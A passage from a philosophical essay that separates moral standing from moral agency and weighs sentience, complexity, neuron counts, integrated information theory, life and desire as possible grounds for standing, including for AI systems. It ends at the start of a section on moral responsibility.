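# When a being gains moral standing and responsibilities toward others

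## The difference between mattering morally and being responsible

Moral philosophers distinguish moral standing, which is the capacity to be wronged, from moral agency, which is the capacity to do wrong. A newborn baby has only the first. Someone who beats a baby wrongs it, but a baby who scratches its mother's eye hurts her without wronging her. The two capacities are easy to confuse because an ordinary adult has both. Philosophers ask what a being must be like to have either, and their test cases include infants, animals, people with severe cognitive disabilities, companies and, more recently, AI systems.

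The philosopher Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that an adult can treat an infant rightly or wrongly, while the infant can do neither to the adult. A being like the infant does no wrong even if it causes serious injury or death, and even if others have to use force to stop it.

### Mattering for one's own sake

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Many authors use "moral status" or "moral considerability" to mean mostly the same thing. A being with moral standing is also called a moral patient, from the old sense of "patient" as one to whom things happen. Regan used the term only for beings that have standing but are not responsible. In the wider and more convenient usage, ordinary adults are moral patients too.

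The most important words in this definition are "for its own sake". Someone who smashes a working car may well act wrongly, but she wrongs the owner, not the car. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum's chapter *Moral Status* uses this case to explain what it would mean for a dog to have standing. If dogs have standing, the harm to the dog is itself a reason not to kick it. Otherwise, kicking a dog is wrong only to the extent that it affects somebody else, such as the person who looks after it.

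DeGrazia and Millum formalize the thought as two conditions: moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and they have those obligations for X's sake. They add that X must have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for X, and that the obligations must rest on those interests. This addition is plausible, but it is a substantive claim because it excludes shrines and mountains, and perhaps trees, before anyone has argued about them. A definition at this stage should leave their status open, as the two-condition version does.

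There can be good reasons to treat something well that have nothing to do with its moral standing. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them cruel to human beings. Others have opposed infanticide partly because it would deprive would-be adoptive parents of a child. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum discuss both arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* and reply that such reasons may be sound, but they are not for the sake of the animal or the baby. They support treating a being as if it had standing, even if it has none.

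Philosophers disagree about whether having moral standing must involve the possibility of being wronged. Utilitarians hold that the best act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. For them, a being counts morally when its pleasures and pains enter the calculation, which doesn't require anyone to owe it anything. Most other theories hold that reasons to act for a being's sake can conflict with the best overall result, and that anyone who ignores those reasons without justification wrongs that being. An earlier edition of the Stanford entry included the possibility of being wronged in its definition of moral status, but the current edition treats it as essential only to the non-utilitarian approach. The earlier definition suits an inquiry into what beings may do to one another, and utilitarians can accept it by holding that we wrong a being when we leave its interests out of the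 calculation.

A being's moral standing does not settle how much it matters or what anyone should do for it. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, describe a moral patient as a being to which others owe *some* moral consideration, and note that this is compatible with a wide range of duties. Nor can we infer a being's standing from the strength of a particular duty. As Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe, it may be worse for a father to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, but the two children have the same standing, and the difference comes from the father's special relationship to his own child. Similarly, there may be far more reason to save an adult human from death than to save a rabbit simply because the human has more to lose, which alone does not show that the rabbit has lower standing.

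### Feeling, and being a person

Two further words, "sentience" and "person", turn up constantly in these debates, and both can smuggle in a conclusion.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, a creature that could feel only pain would be sentient. A being that saw colours but never had a pleasant or unpleasant experience would be conscious but not sentient. Butlin and Lappas suggest that the gap between consciousness and sentience may be small in practice, at least for conscious beings that act, because acting tends to involve evaluating things as better or worse. Many philosophers think sentience is what gives a being moral standing, but this is a claim about the world and doesn't follow from the definition of either term.

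"Person" is the harder of the two terms to define. In its descriptive sense, as Regan explains in a later article, calling someone a person means crediting them with a set of capacities that non-persons lack. Philosophers disagree about which capacities belong in the set. John Locke thought a person is a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. DeGrazia and Millum develop this into the idea of narrative identity, in which a person understands herself as persisting over time and having something like a life story. By that test, every cognitively normal human being past the toddler years is a person. Newborns are not persons, although DeGrazia and Millum have no doubt that newborns have moral standing.

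In its moral sense, "person" means a being with full moral standing, whatever its capacities. Someone who thinks that all sentient beings have equal standing could call a bird a person without supposing that it has a life story. In law, corporations and ships are also persons. An argument can go wrong if it switches between these senses. For example, "Newborns are not persons" sounds monstrous if "person" means a being that fully matters, but it is nearly a truism if "person" means a being that thinks of itself as having a past and a future.

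It is safest to define a person as a being with the highest moral standing ordinarily recognised, and to treat reason, self-awareness and moral agency as the usual theories of why a being has that standing. Jaworska and Tannenbaum report that people commonly give the highest standing to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as well as to unimpaired adults. They also think no existing theory fully explains why all these humans would have that standing when most animals don't.

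### Two senses of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can have duties and that others can hold to account for keeping or breaking them. On Regan's demanding account, moral agents can use impartial moral principles to decide what they ought to do, and can then freely choose whether to do it. Other accounts put more weight on feelings such as sympathy and guilt. Whichever abilities are required, they make up a being's capacity for responsibility. The most important is the ability to recognise and act on reasons that concern others.

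Being an agent is not enough to make a being morally responsible. In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Nicolas Delon (2024) pictures children on a playground and dogs in a park. Both are agents of some sort, and the dogs even play by tacit rules. If a fight breaks out, an adult may reprimand the dogs or the children but will not hold them morally responsible. The parents, however, may be to blame for what happens to either group.

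The word "responsible" covers at least two things here, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* labels prospective and retrospective. Prospective responsibility is a matter of duties: a parent is responsible for looking after a child, and a captain for the safety of the ship. Retrospective responsibility is accountability for what one has done. If the ship goes down and people say that the captain was responsible, they mean that he is a fit target of blame or punishment, or at least that he has some explaining to do. (In a third use the word has no moral content. A faulty gasket can be responsible for a breakdown, and a newborn for a sleepless night.)

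The two senses normally occur together. People blame the captain, for example, because the ship's safety was his job. Andrew Eshleman gives an everyday example in a 2008 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A passer-by who comes upon a car accident may deserve praise for pulling a child from the burning car, or blame for not using a mobile phone to call for help. The blame makes sense only if the passer-by ought to have called.

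A person can have a duty to make amends without being at fault. Suppose that John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. He could not have helped it, and few people would blame him, yet many would say that he ought to pay something towards the damage. A person can also fail in a duty without being to blame. A clerk who hands over the contents of a safe at gunpoint had a duty to guard them, but the threat excuses her. She is still the kind of being that others can hold to account, even though they should not do so on this occasion, whereas a newborn is excused because it is not yet that kind of being.

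Following rules does not make a being responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dutiful child, whom people do not usually call responsible because he obeys rather than judging for himself what he ought to do. The law draws a cruder line by setting an age of criminal responsibility, so a child under, say, twelve cannot be punished for murder.

### Whom ethics protects and whom it binds

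The question "when does a being become a subject of ethics?" has no single answer because "subject" can mean a being that is owed moral consideration or one that has moral duties. Regan uses "subject-of-a-life" to identify whom others must respect, namely any being with beliefs, memory, an emotional life and a welfare of its own. Vincent Müller (2021) uses "subject" in nearly the opposite sense in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He discusses AI systems as objects of ethics when they are tools that people make and use, and as subjects when he turns to machine ethics and artificial moral agents. The philosopher Mark Rowlands, whose work Delon examines, uses "moral subject" in a third sense, for a being that acts for moral reasons but is not responsible for doing so. He thinks that some animals fit this description.

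People matter morally years before they have responsibilities toward others. On the common view, a child has full moral standing from birth at the latest and takes on duties gradually during childhood.

Since standing and agency are different properties, there are four possible combinations.

| | Not a moral agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No moral standing** | A stone | Disputed: companies and unfeeling machines are the proposed cases |
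| **Moral standing** | A newborn | An ordinary adult |

Few people dispute what belongs in three of the cells. According to Regan, Kant held that only moral agents are ends in themselves, with an equal right to respect. Taken strictly, that would make moral agents and moral patients the same class, so the newborn's cell, for beings that matter morally but aren't responsible, would be empty. Regan himself thinks that many beings belong in that cell, including many animals, and that their value equals that of any adult.

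The top right-hand cell is harder, because a candidate can fail to belong there in two ways. The first is that it may not be a moral agent. Companies adopt policies and can explain their past decisions, which looks like agency, but an old complaint is that they have "no soul to damn, no body to kick". Luciano Floridi, in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, defends a "mind-less morality" in which artificial systems can be moral agents without free will, mental states or even responsibility. If a moral agent must by definition be responsible for what it does, Floridi's systems do not qualify, so some of the disagreement about this cell is only about how to define "moral agent".

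Alternatively, the candidate may be an agent that also has moral standing, in which case it belongs in the same category as the ordinary adult. Andreas Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, argues that there could be individuals whose autonomy merits respect even though nothing could go well or badly for them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler, who argues that the core capacities for moral agency do not require consciousness, and Ladak, who argues that AI systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have standing without it. If every candidate either lacks agency or has standing, all moral agents are moral patients.

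People do not fully separate the capacity to feel from moral responsibility. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) surveyed how people see various AI systems and other entities. The more capacity to feel people saw in an entity, the more they tended to regard it as a moral patient, and this link was more than twice as strong as the link between perceived agency and moral patienthood. But perceived feeling was also tied to *moral agency*, about as closely as perceived agency was. The survey measured beliefs, so it cannot show which entities are moral patients or moral agents, but it suggests that many people would find an unfeeling moral agent an odd idea.

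The table also treats moral standing and responsibility as yes-or-no questions, though both may be matters of degree. A seven-year-old is more capable of responsibility than a newborn and less capable than an adult, and some philosophers think that standing comes in degrees too.

The table sorts the cases but does not explain what a newborn has and a stone lacks that gives the newborn moral standing, or what an adult has gained since infancy that makes it fair to hold her responsible. Because adults have both standing and responsibility, it is unclear whether one explains the other. Adults might matter *because* they can be responsible, or they might matter for the same reason newborns do and become responsible later. The table also leaves open where the boundaries between the cells fall, and whether they are sharp or gradual.

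Those who believe in full moral standing generally agree that it is wrong to kill a being that has it merely to save one or several others, though they allow that it might be permissible when a very large number of lives are at stake. If a responsible being must not sacrifice others unduly, it needs to know what makes a sacrifice undue, and whether the answer changes when the one sacrificed is an infant or an animal, which has no duties of its own.

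## Complexity and the capacities that give a being standing

A newborn is far more complex than a stone, which may seem to explain why only the newborn has moral standing. People who see nothing wrong with swatting a fly often say that flies are simple, while campaigners for elephants and great apes point to the animals' large brains. If complexity is the grounding property, the feature that explains why a being has standing, then anything complex enough has standing, whatever else is true of it. On a more modest view, certain capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain, explain standing, and complexity matters only because those capacities require it.

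The claim is also vague without a measure of complexity. One could count a thing's parts, estimate the work that went into arranging them, or assess how far they operate as a single whole.

### Counting neurons

For animals, the easiest parts to count are neurons, the cells that carry signals through the nervous system.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Ratio to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 1 to 285 million |
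| Honeybee | just under 1 million | 1 to 90,000 |
| Chicken | 220 million | 1 to 390 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 to 1 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 3 to 1 |

Ranking animals by neuron count would put the elephant first in moral importance. Someone who multiplied each animal's welfare by its neuron count would treat an elephant's pain as three times as important as a similar pain in a human. They would also give ninety thousand honeybees, roughly the population of two busy hives, the same weight as one person.

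The elephant's lead in neurons comes from its cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement. When the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted an elephant's neurons in 2014, they found nearly 98 per cent of them there. The human cerebellum also has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, about 69 billion against 16 billion, according to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in a passage that Scott Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi adds that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness. If we count only the cortex, humans have nearly three times as many neurons as elephants, but that count depends on a judgment about what each part of the brain does and is no longer a measure of complexity.

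Some writers use neuron counts to compare animals. The blogger Scott Alexander weighed beef against chicken by noting that cows have about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens and that most people value a cow about ten times as much. He then rounded up generously and treated one cow as worth twenty chickens. Adam Shriver quotes this calculation in the case against the method that he wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Shriver's subject is moral weight, or how much a being's welfare should count in comparisons between species, rather than whether the being has standing at all, but most of his points bear on both questions.

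He begins with the assumption that more neurons mean more information processing. A brain's processing capacity also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they lie, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains. Neuron counts are attractive mainly because they can be measured, but that advantage is lost when we try to measure processing capacity itself, because nobody can yet measure all of these factors across a whole brain.

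Even an accurate measure of processing would have to track something that matters morally. Intelligence is one candidate, but few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would do badly on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can tell herself it will soon be over and a simpler animal perhaps cannot. Another candidate is intensity of feeling, but the evidence from human brains is inconsistent. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in a particular region, and others link more pain with less brain volume in areas associated with pain. Brain imaging has not produced a reliable way to identify pain in all conditions, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

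The best argument for neuron counts is that every capacity relevant to welfare needs some minimum of neural machinery. Pain, for instance, seems to require a representation of the body in space, a way of registering intensity and a connection to behaviour. Rethink Priorities accepts this but points to bees, which recognise by one sense objects they have met through another, adapt their behaviour flexibly and appear to play, all abilities that researchers once thought needed a large brain. It is therefore better to test an animal for a capacity than to infer it from a neuron count. Rethink Priorities would keep neuron counts as one factor among many. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, also grants that using them is clearly better than ignoring animals' interests.

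### Organised complexity

A defender of complexity can reply that neuron counts are a crude measure, because a large number of parts may lack organisation. In *Universal Ethics* (2019), Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye offer a better measure, organised complexity. They hold that it is valuable in itself, wherever it occurs, and that any intelligent being should preserve and increase it.

Their measure comes from theoretical computer science. Suppose a string of 0s and 1s describes an object completely. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Random strings score highest because no short program will produce them, but nobody thinks of random noise as richly organised. Vidal and Delahaye therefore prefer logical depth, which is the *time* the shortest program takes to run. A string of a million zeros has little depth because a short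 program prints it quickly. A random string also has little depth, because its shortest program more or less contains the string and only has to copy it out. The first million digits of π have a lot of depth because the program that prints them is short but has to do a lot of calculation.

On this view, living things have value because evolution, growth and learning have put a lot of computation into them. Books, symphonies, scientific theories and microprocessors also have value, as does the blockchain, the long computed record behind Bitcoin.

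Much of this is attractive as an account of what is worth keeping. Burning the last copy of a symphony would be a loss, even if nobody alive wanted to hear it. But a loss need not wrong the thing lost, and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a symphony. Vidal and Delahaye also admit that, applied strictly to people, their view would seem, oddly, to make a genius more valuable than an average person. They avoid this by appealing to the common assumption that human lives have equal value and to the social difficulties of denying it, neither of which has anything to do with logical depth.

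Copies cause a similar problem. Two identical books contain hardly more organised complexity than one, so if the aim is to maximise total organised complexity, an exact duplicate of a person would add almost nothing, and the duplicate's death would remove almost nothing. Vidal and Delahaye mention another possible aim, adding up the complexity of each component separately, which would count the duplicate in full. They do not choose between the two aims.

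Pain is the more serious difficulty. Vidal and Delahaye say that hurting a human being is bad because it makes the person less effective and damages her structural richness. They treat pleasure and pain as having evolved to keep organisms intact. On that account, it's unclear why an hour of agony that left no damage would be bad. Most people would think the agony was bad whether or not it damaged the person's structure.

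### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most serious attempt to connect a kind of complexity with feeling. Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness, so it has no direct implications for moral standing. But if it is right, a system's organisation determines whether it has experiences, and the right kind of complexity would come very close to being a ground of moral standing.

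The quantity it measures, written Φ and pronounced "phi", is roughly how much a system works as one thing. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified version. Take a system whose parts affect one another from one moment to the next, and divide the parts into two groups, A and B. Hold B's parts fixed, set A's parts at random, and see how much B's next state varies. If B comes out the same whatever A was doing, A has no influence on it. If B varies, we can measure the variation in bits and call it EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

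Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Calculating Φ means repeating this for every possible way of dividing the system in two and finding the division across which the least influence passes, allowing for the sizes of the groups. The influence across that division is the system's Φ. Two computers with no connection between them have a joint Φ of zero, however powerful each is. A light sensor has a tiny positive Φ, and Tononi accepts that it is therefore conscious to a tiny degree.

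The calculation is infeasible for real brains because the number of possible divisions doubles with every part added. Even the roundworm's 302 neurons can be split in two in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. IIT's proponents have refined the definition, as *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* notes, though the basic idea has survived.

Aaronson's objection would hold even if these practical problems were solved. He describes a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers, the sort of operation that corrects errors on a DVD. He chooses the table so that every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs. The system's Φ is then about half the information it contains. With around a hundred trillion entries in the list, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain. So if Φ measures consciousness,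 this system would be more conscious than we are, even though it does nothing that anyone would call thinking.

Tononi replied that even simpler systems are conscious, including a flat square grid of XOR gates, electronic switches that output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. According to Aaronson, the Φ of such a grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. Cutting a square grid in half means cutting a whole row of connections, and a bigger grid has a longer row. Gates arranged in a single line can be separated by one cut, so their Φ stays small however many there are. The Φ of a grid therefore has no upper limit as the grid grows. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that the theory implies a grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times your amount of consciousness.

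Tononi thinks that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts rather than by common sense, which for centuries led people to believe that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answers that we have no instrument for detecting consciousness and can only begin from clear cases. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would reject the thermometer. He also points out that Tononi relies on a clear case himself. Tononi counts it in the theory's favour that the cerebellum, which everyone agrees contributes little to consciousness, appears badly suited to integrating information because its modules have few connections with one another. But if common opinion is enough to establish that the cerebellum is not conscious, it should also be enough to establish that the grid is not.

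This seems right, but it doesn't refute all of IIT. Aaronson allows that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness, and that looking for integration may be a decent way to find the brain regions involved. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, finds Aaronson's counterexamples convincing but suspects that Φ also fails to measure integration properly. If he is correct, IIT may count the grid as conscious partly because of its formula rather than the idea behind it.

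### What the experiment in *Nature* tested

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports a large experimental test of IIT and one of its main rivals, global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a leading role. Supporters of the two theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The researchers showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with a scanner, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

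Some of IIT's predictions held. Its supporters expect the basis of consciousness to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex, and activity there continued for about as long as the image stayed on the screen. Using electrodes in that region, the researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for roughly the duration of the image, compared with about 70 per cent for a few tenths of a second at the front. But IIT also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised throughout the experience, and Ferrante and colleagues did not find this. That is a problem for IIT, which holds that the connections within a network determine what it experiences. The rival theory also had problems, mainly because it predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, and this was generally absent. The consortium declined to judge between the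 two theories, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

These results do not settle the argument about the grid. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the experiment tested each theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness arises, because the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. A supporter of IIT could revise the theory's anatomical claims and keep Φ, while a critic could accept every prediction about the cortex and still deny that a grid of logic gates feels anything.

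Suppose Tononi is right that the grid is conscious. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, on the current version of IIT, a conscious system "exists for itself" as a whole that cannot be reduced to its parts. This means only that the system has a point of view, not that it matters for its own sake. Tononi compares the grid's experience to looking at empty space. A being that experienced blank space forever, and never found it pleasant or tedious, would be conscious but not sentient, and we would still need a reason to think it could be better or worse off.

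### A storm has nothing at stake

A hurricane is complex by almost any standard. It draws heat from warm seawater, and its winds circle a calm centre and extend across hundreds of kilometres. It keeps its shape for days while the air in it is constantly replaced. Small differences affect its path so much that no forecaster can say exactly where it will be in two weeks.

When a hurricane reaches land, it loses its source of heat and breaks up. Nothing has gone badly for the hurricane, even though people say it is dying, because it was not trying to stay over water and had no use for the heat. An engineer who found a way to break up hurricanes would have to consider the people and wildlife in their path, and perhaps the rain that farmers would lose, but not the interests of the hurricane itself.

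In *Ethics and Complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen argue that chaos theory can explain how a butterfly's flapping wings might lead to a hurricane, but that, like the rest of modern physics, it does not deal with agents that have goals, which are central to ethics. The storm example suggests that a being has moral standing only if events can be good or bad for it. The main theories of standing disagree about what a being needs for this to be true.

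### Being alive

A bacterium is much smaller than a hurricane, but unlike the hurricane, it repairs its outer membrane, swims towards sugar and makes copies of itself. We can tell a healthy bacterium from a damaged one by asking what its parts are for. A change in a hurricane's shape isn't damage, because its parts have no function.

Kenneth Goodpaster argued in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) that being alive is enough for moral standing. A tree needs water and light, and it can flourish or wither whether or not anyone cares about it. Goodpaster thought that philosophers who require a capacity for feeling mistake a means for an end. Pain and pleasure evolved because they help animals stay alive, so it would be strange if they mattered morally and the life they protect did not. Since standing does not settle how much a thing matters, a person can think that a plant has standing and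 still eat it.

Paul Taylor developed the view further in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described each organism as a "teleological center of life", meaning a unified system of activities directed towards its own survival and well-being. Taylor saw that having a good of one's own does not automatically give others a reason to respect it. To supply that reason, he appealed to a general outlook on nature in which humans are one species among many that depend on one another, and are not inherently superior to the rest. He gives readers who don't share that outlook little reason to conclude that they should respect every organism.

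The main objection is that nothing matters *to* the tree, even though a withering tree fails by a standard we can describe. Machines can fail by such standards too. Rust is bad for a car in much the way that drought is bad for a tree. Taylor replied that a machine's purposes come from its makers, while an organism's are its own. But an organism's purposes have a source too, in natural selection. John Basl and Ronald Sandler have argued that there is no sound way to say that organisms have a good of their own without saying the same of artefacts. If they are right, either the life account extends to cars or its defenders need to find something else that makes life special.

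Goodpaster's argument about pain and Vidal and Delahaye's similar argument about complexity are both weaker than they look. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive, but that does not mean sight is valuable only for survival. A capacity that evolved as a means of survival can become one of the things that make survival worthwhile.

### Floridi's information objects

Luciano Floridi accepts the comparison between organisms and other things but draws the opposite conclusion. He asks why we should stop at living things when we have already extended moral worth beyond human beings. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he holds that every entity has some minimal moral worth.

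His argument depends on the idea of a level of abstraction, a choice about which features of a thing to consider. We can describe Mary as a particular woman, a human being, an animal, a living thing or a physical body, leaving out more at each step. At the most general level she is an "information object", a bundle of properties and rules for how it behaves. A chess pawn is also an information object. Its position, its colour and the moves it can make are what make it a pawn, so if the wooden piece goes missing the players can use a cork instead.

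Floridi begins with Kant's view that rational beings have intrinsic worth, then imagines a person, Mary, losing her capacities one at a time. Even if she were reduced to a body without a brain, he thinks, we would still feel that she deserved some respect, and Kant could not explain why. Limiting moral standing to sentient beings or living things seems arbitrary to him because it favors one level of abstraction over another. He also argues from history that the scope of ethical concern has steadily widened, from the citizen to the whole biosphere, and could widen again.

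Floridi makes the broadest claim of all, since on his account even simple things have standing. A pawn is as much an information object as a person, and he explicitly separates information objects from the quantities of information that computer scientists measure. Complexity therefore could not be what gives a being standing on his account.

The respect that many people feel for a body without a brain has other possible explanations, such as their regard for the woman she was or for her family. The history of moral progress does not obviously support Floridi either. When people came to accept that slaves and animals mattered, they could point to someone who had been suffering all along, and nobody has done the same for the pawn. A standing that belongs to everything also gives little guidance, since any action alters some information objects and destroys others. Floridi can say that these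 objects' claims are slight and easily overridden, but the other theories would still have to explain why Mary's claims are so much stronger.

### Feeling

Sentience provides a principled threshold for moral standing. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that a being must be able to suffer and enjoy things to have interests at all. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it will suffer, whereas a stone has no such interest because nothing done to it could affect its welfare.

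Singer then argues that once a being has interests, we should give them the same consideration as anyone else's similar interests. On this view, discounting a pain because a mouse feels it is like discounting a pain because of the sufferer's race. He would give two equally bad pains equal weight even if one creature's brain were a thousand times simpler than the other's.

The view that sentience gives a being moral standing is strong in large part because anyone can check its central premise. A person with a burned hand doesn't need a theory to see why the pain is bad. This may also be why most authors tie standing to sentience rather than to consciousness alone. As *Artificial Persons* puts it, moral claims are easier to derive from pleasure and pain than from experience that is neither pleasant nor painful.

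Hardly anyone now denies that sentience is sufficient for standing, but there is a serious objection to the claim that it is necessary. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines conscious beings with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They reason, perceive their surroundings and pursue projects such as science, but they never enjoy success or mind failure. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Anyone who agrees must base the Vulcan's standing on something other than sentience.

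Another objection is that basing moral standing on feeling leaves out too much of what matters about people. *Artificial Persons* argues that we would seriously wrong a person by treating her as *merely* sentient, as if we owed her only pleasant experiences and freedom from pain. This is surely true, but it concerns what we owe to beings who can reason and act morally. A sentientist can agree that such beings have further claims and still hold that moral standing begins with feeling.

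### Being the subject of a life

Tom Regan objected that utilitarians like Singer, who add up pleasures and pains, treat individuals like cups whose only value lies in the sweet or bitter liquid they contain. On this view, we should break one cup if doing so would let us fill two others. Regan wanted a theory in which individuals themselves have value, not just their experiences.

Tom Regan held that all subjects-of-a-life have inherent value, and have it equally. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memory, emotions, a welfare and a sense of its own future. It can act in pursuit of its goals, and it remains the same individual over time. Regan thought that normal mammals of a year or more clearly met this description.

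Regan's account is the most demanding of those based on an inner life, and it comes closest to the intuition that complexity matters. A creature with a remembered past and an expected future has a more complex mind than one that only feels heat and hunger. But Regan values a particular kind of mental unity. A weather computer is complex but, as far as anyone knows, has no such unity.

The main objection to Regan's description is that it leaves out creatures that can plainly be hurt. If a fish feels pain but has no sense of its future, it is not a subject-of-a-life, but its pain still seems to be a reason not to hook it. Newborn babies may not meet the full description either. Regan answered that he had claimed only that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for inherent value, not that it is necessary. He therefore doesn't have to say that newborns do not matter, but his account doesn't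 explain what gives them their standing. It may explain what is lost when a subject-of-a-life dies better than it explains where standing starts.

### Wanting things without feeling anything

Chalmers's Vulcan has goals, and perhaps killing it would be wrong because it would disregard them. An independent argument supports this view. Suppose a novelist wants her last book to survive, but while she is away on a long voyage, her brother burns the only manuscript. She dies at sea without finding out. Many people would say that this made her life go worse, although she never felt any different. If a frustrated desire can be bad for someone who never feels the frustration, it might also be bad for a being that never feels anything.

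Ali Ladak defends a version of this idea in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?* (2024). He assumes that sentient AI systems would have standing and asks whether others could. He finds a strong case for including conscious systems that have preferences and goals but no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, like the Vulcans. His wider claim also covers non-conscious systems whose preferences and goals are complex enough. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) also consider desires and goals as a possible basis for standing in AI systems that feel nothing.

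An obvious objection is that even very simple systems have goals. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees and a chess program protects its king, but we don't wrong the program by switching it off when it is winning. Ladak can answer that these goals are too simple, which is why he requires complexity in systems that are not conscious. His is the one account in which complexity still seems to be part of the ground of moral standing. But if nothing matters to the chess program, adding plans, memories and goals about its own goals may just give us a more impressive machine to which nothing matters. Perhaps at some point the additions produce real desires, like the novelist's. In that case the desires would give the system standing, and complexity would be how it came to have them.

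The novelist's case does not settle the matter, because she was a conscious person, and we may think her desire counted because she felt strongly about her book while she was alive. The argument is stronger for the Vulcan, who at least has a point of view, than for a system that has none, though a sentientist can still reject it in both cases.

### Complexity as a clue

In most of these disputes, complexity gives us no further reason to grant or deny a being standing once we know its other relevant properties. If we know that an animal feels pain, its small brain is no reason to deny it standing. Nor would having a trillion parts be a reason to grant standing to a machine we knew had no feelings, desires or good of its own. A true ground of standing would still matter once we knew these things. This counts against complexity as a ground even though philosophers disagree about which of the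 other properties is the right one, and some would add the capacities for reason and moral choice.

Complexity can still be evidence when we do not know whether a being has the relevant capacity. Feeling pain probably takes some minimum of machinery, which a single neuron is unlikely to have. But nobody knows what that minimum is, and once an animal might be above it, having more neurons is a poor guide to whether it feels pain. Scientists have proposed more direct tests. Rethink Priorities mentions trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap in time, and unlimited associative learning, an open-ended ability to learn about new combinations of things. These tests are also disputed, but they at least measure something an animal does that might depend on experience.

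Complexity is also weaker evidence of these capacities outside the animal kingdom. Among animals with broadly similar nervous systems, more neurons may go with more of the abilities we care about, because those systems evolved to do similar jobs. Hurricanes, grids of logic gates and blockchains did not arise that way, so their complexity is not evidence of an inner life. Even for an animal, knowing everything about its complexity may not be enough to tell whether it has one. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 of the roundworm's neurons and still do not know whether it feels anything.

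## What a being needs in order to be responsible

Feeling may be enough for moral standing, but a being needs other abilities before it can owe anything to others. Nobody would blame a roundworm for anything, even if it does feel pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone morally responsible roughly means crediting her with certain powers and seeing what she did as the result of her using them. Philosophers disagree about which powers these are, and their accounts range from undemanding to very demanding. Several of the stricter accounts began as objections to less demanding ones.

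One case helps to show how the accounts differ. Carl sees an elderly neighbour come home from the bank with £900 in her bag. He waits until the stairwell is empty, pushes her down the stairs and takes the money. She breaks her hip. Carl is not angry with her, and he feels little afterwards. He has psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a habit of manipulating people, and little empathy or remorse. Clinicians usually assess it with Robert Hare's checklist, which scores twenty traits from 0 to 2 each. Many North American researchers apply the label at a total of 30 or more.

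### Acting for a goal

To be responsible, a being must at least *do* something. If Carl had tripped and fallen against his neighbour, she would have suffered the same injury, but by accident. Instead, he acted with a goal and would have changed his behaviour to suit it, for example by waiting if someone had been on the stairs.

A cat stalking a sparrow acts toward a goal, but few people think the cat is to blame for killing the bird. Goal-directed action also doesn't distinguish people who can control their desires from people who can't. Thomas Hobbes thought that a person acts freely when her own will causes the act. But as Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) explain in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, a kleptomaniac's thefts also come from her own will, though she may feel that the desire behind them is alien to her.

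### Caring which desire wins

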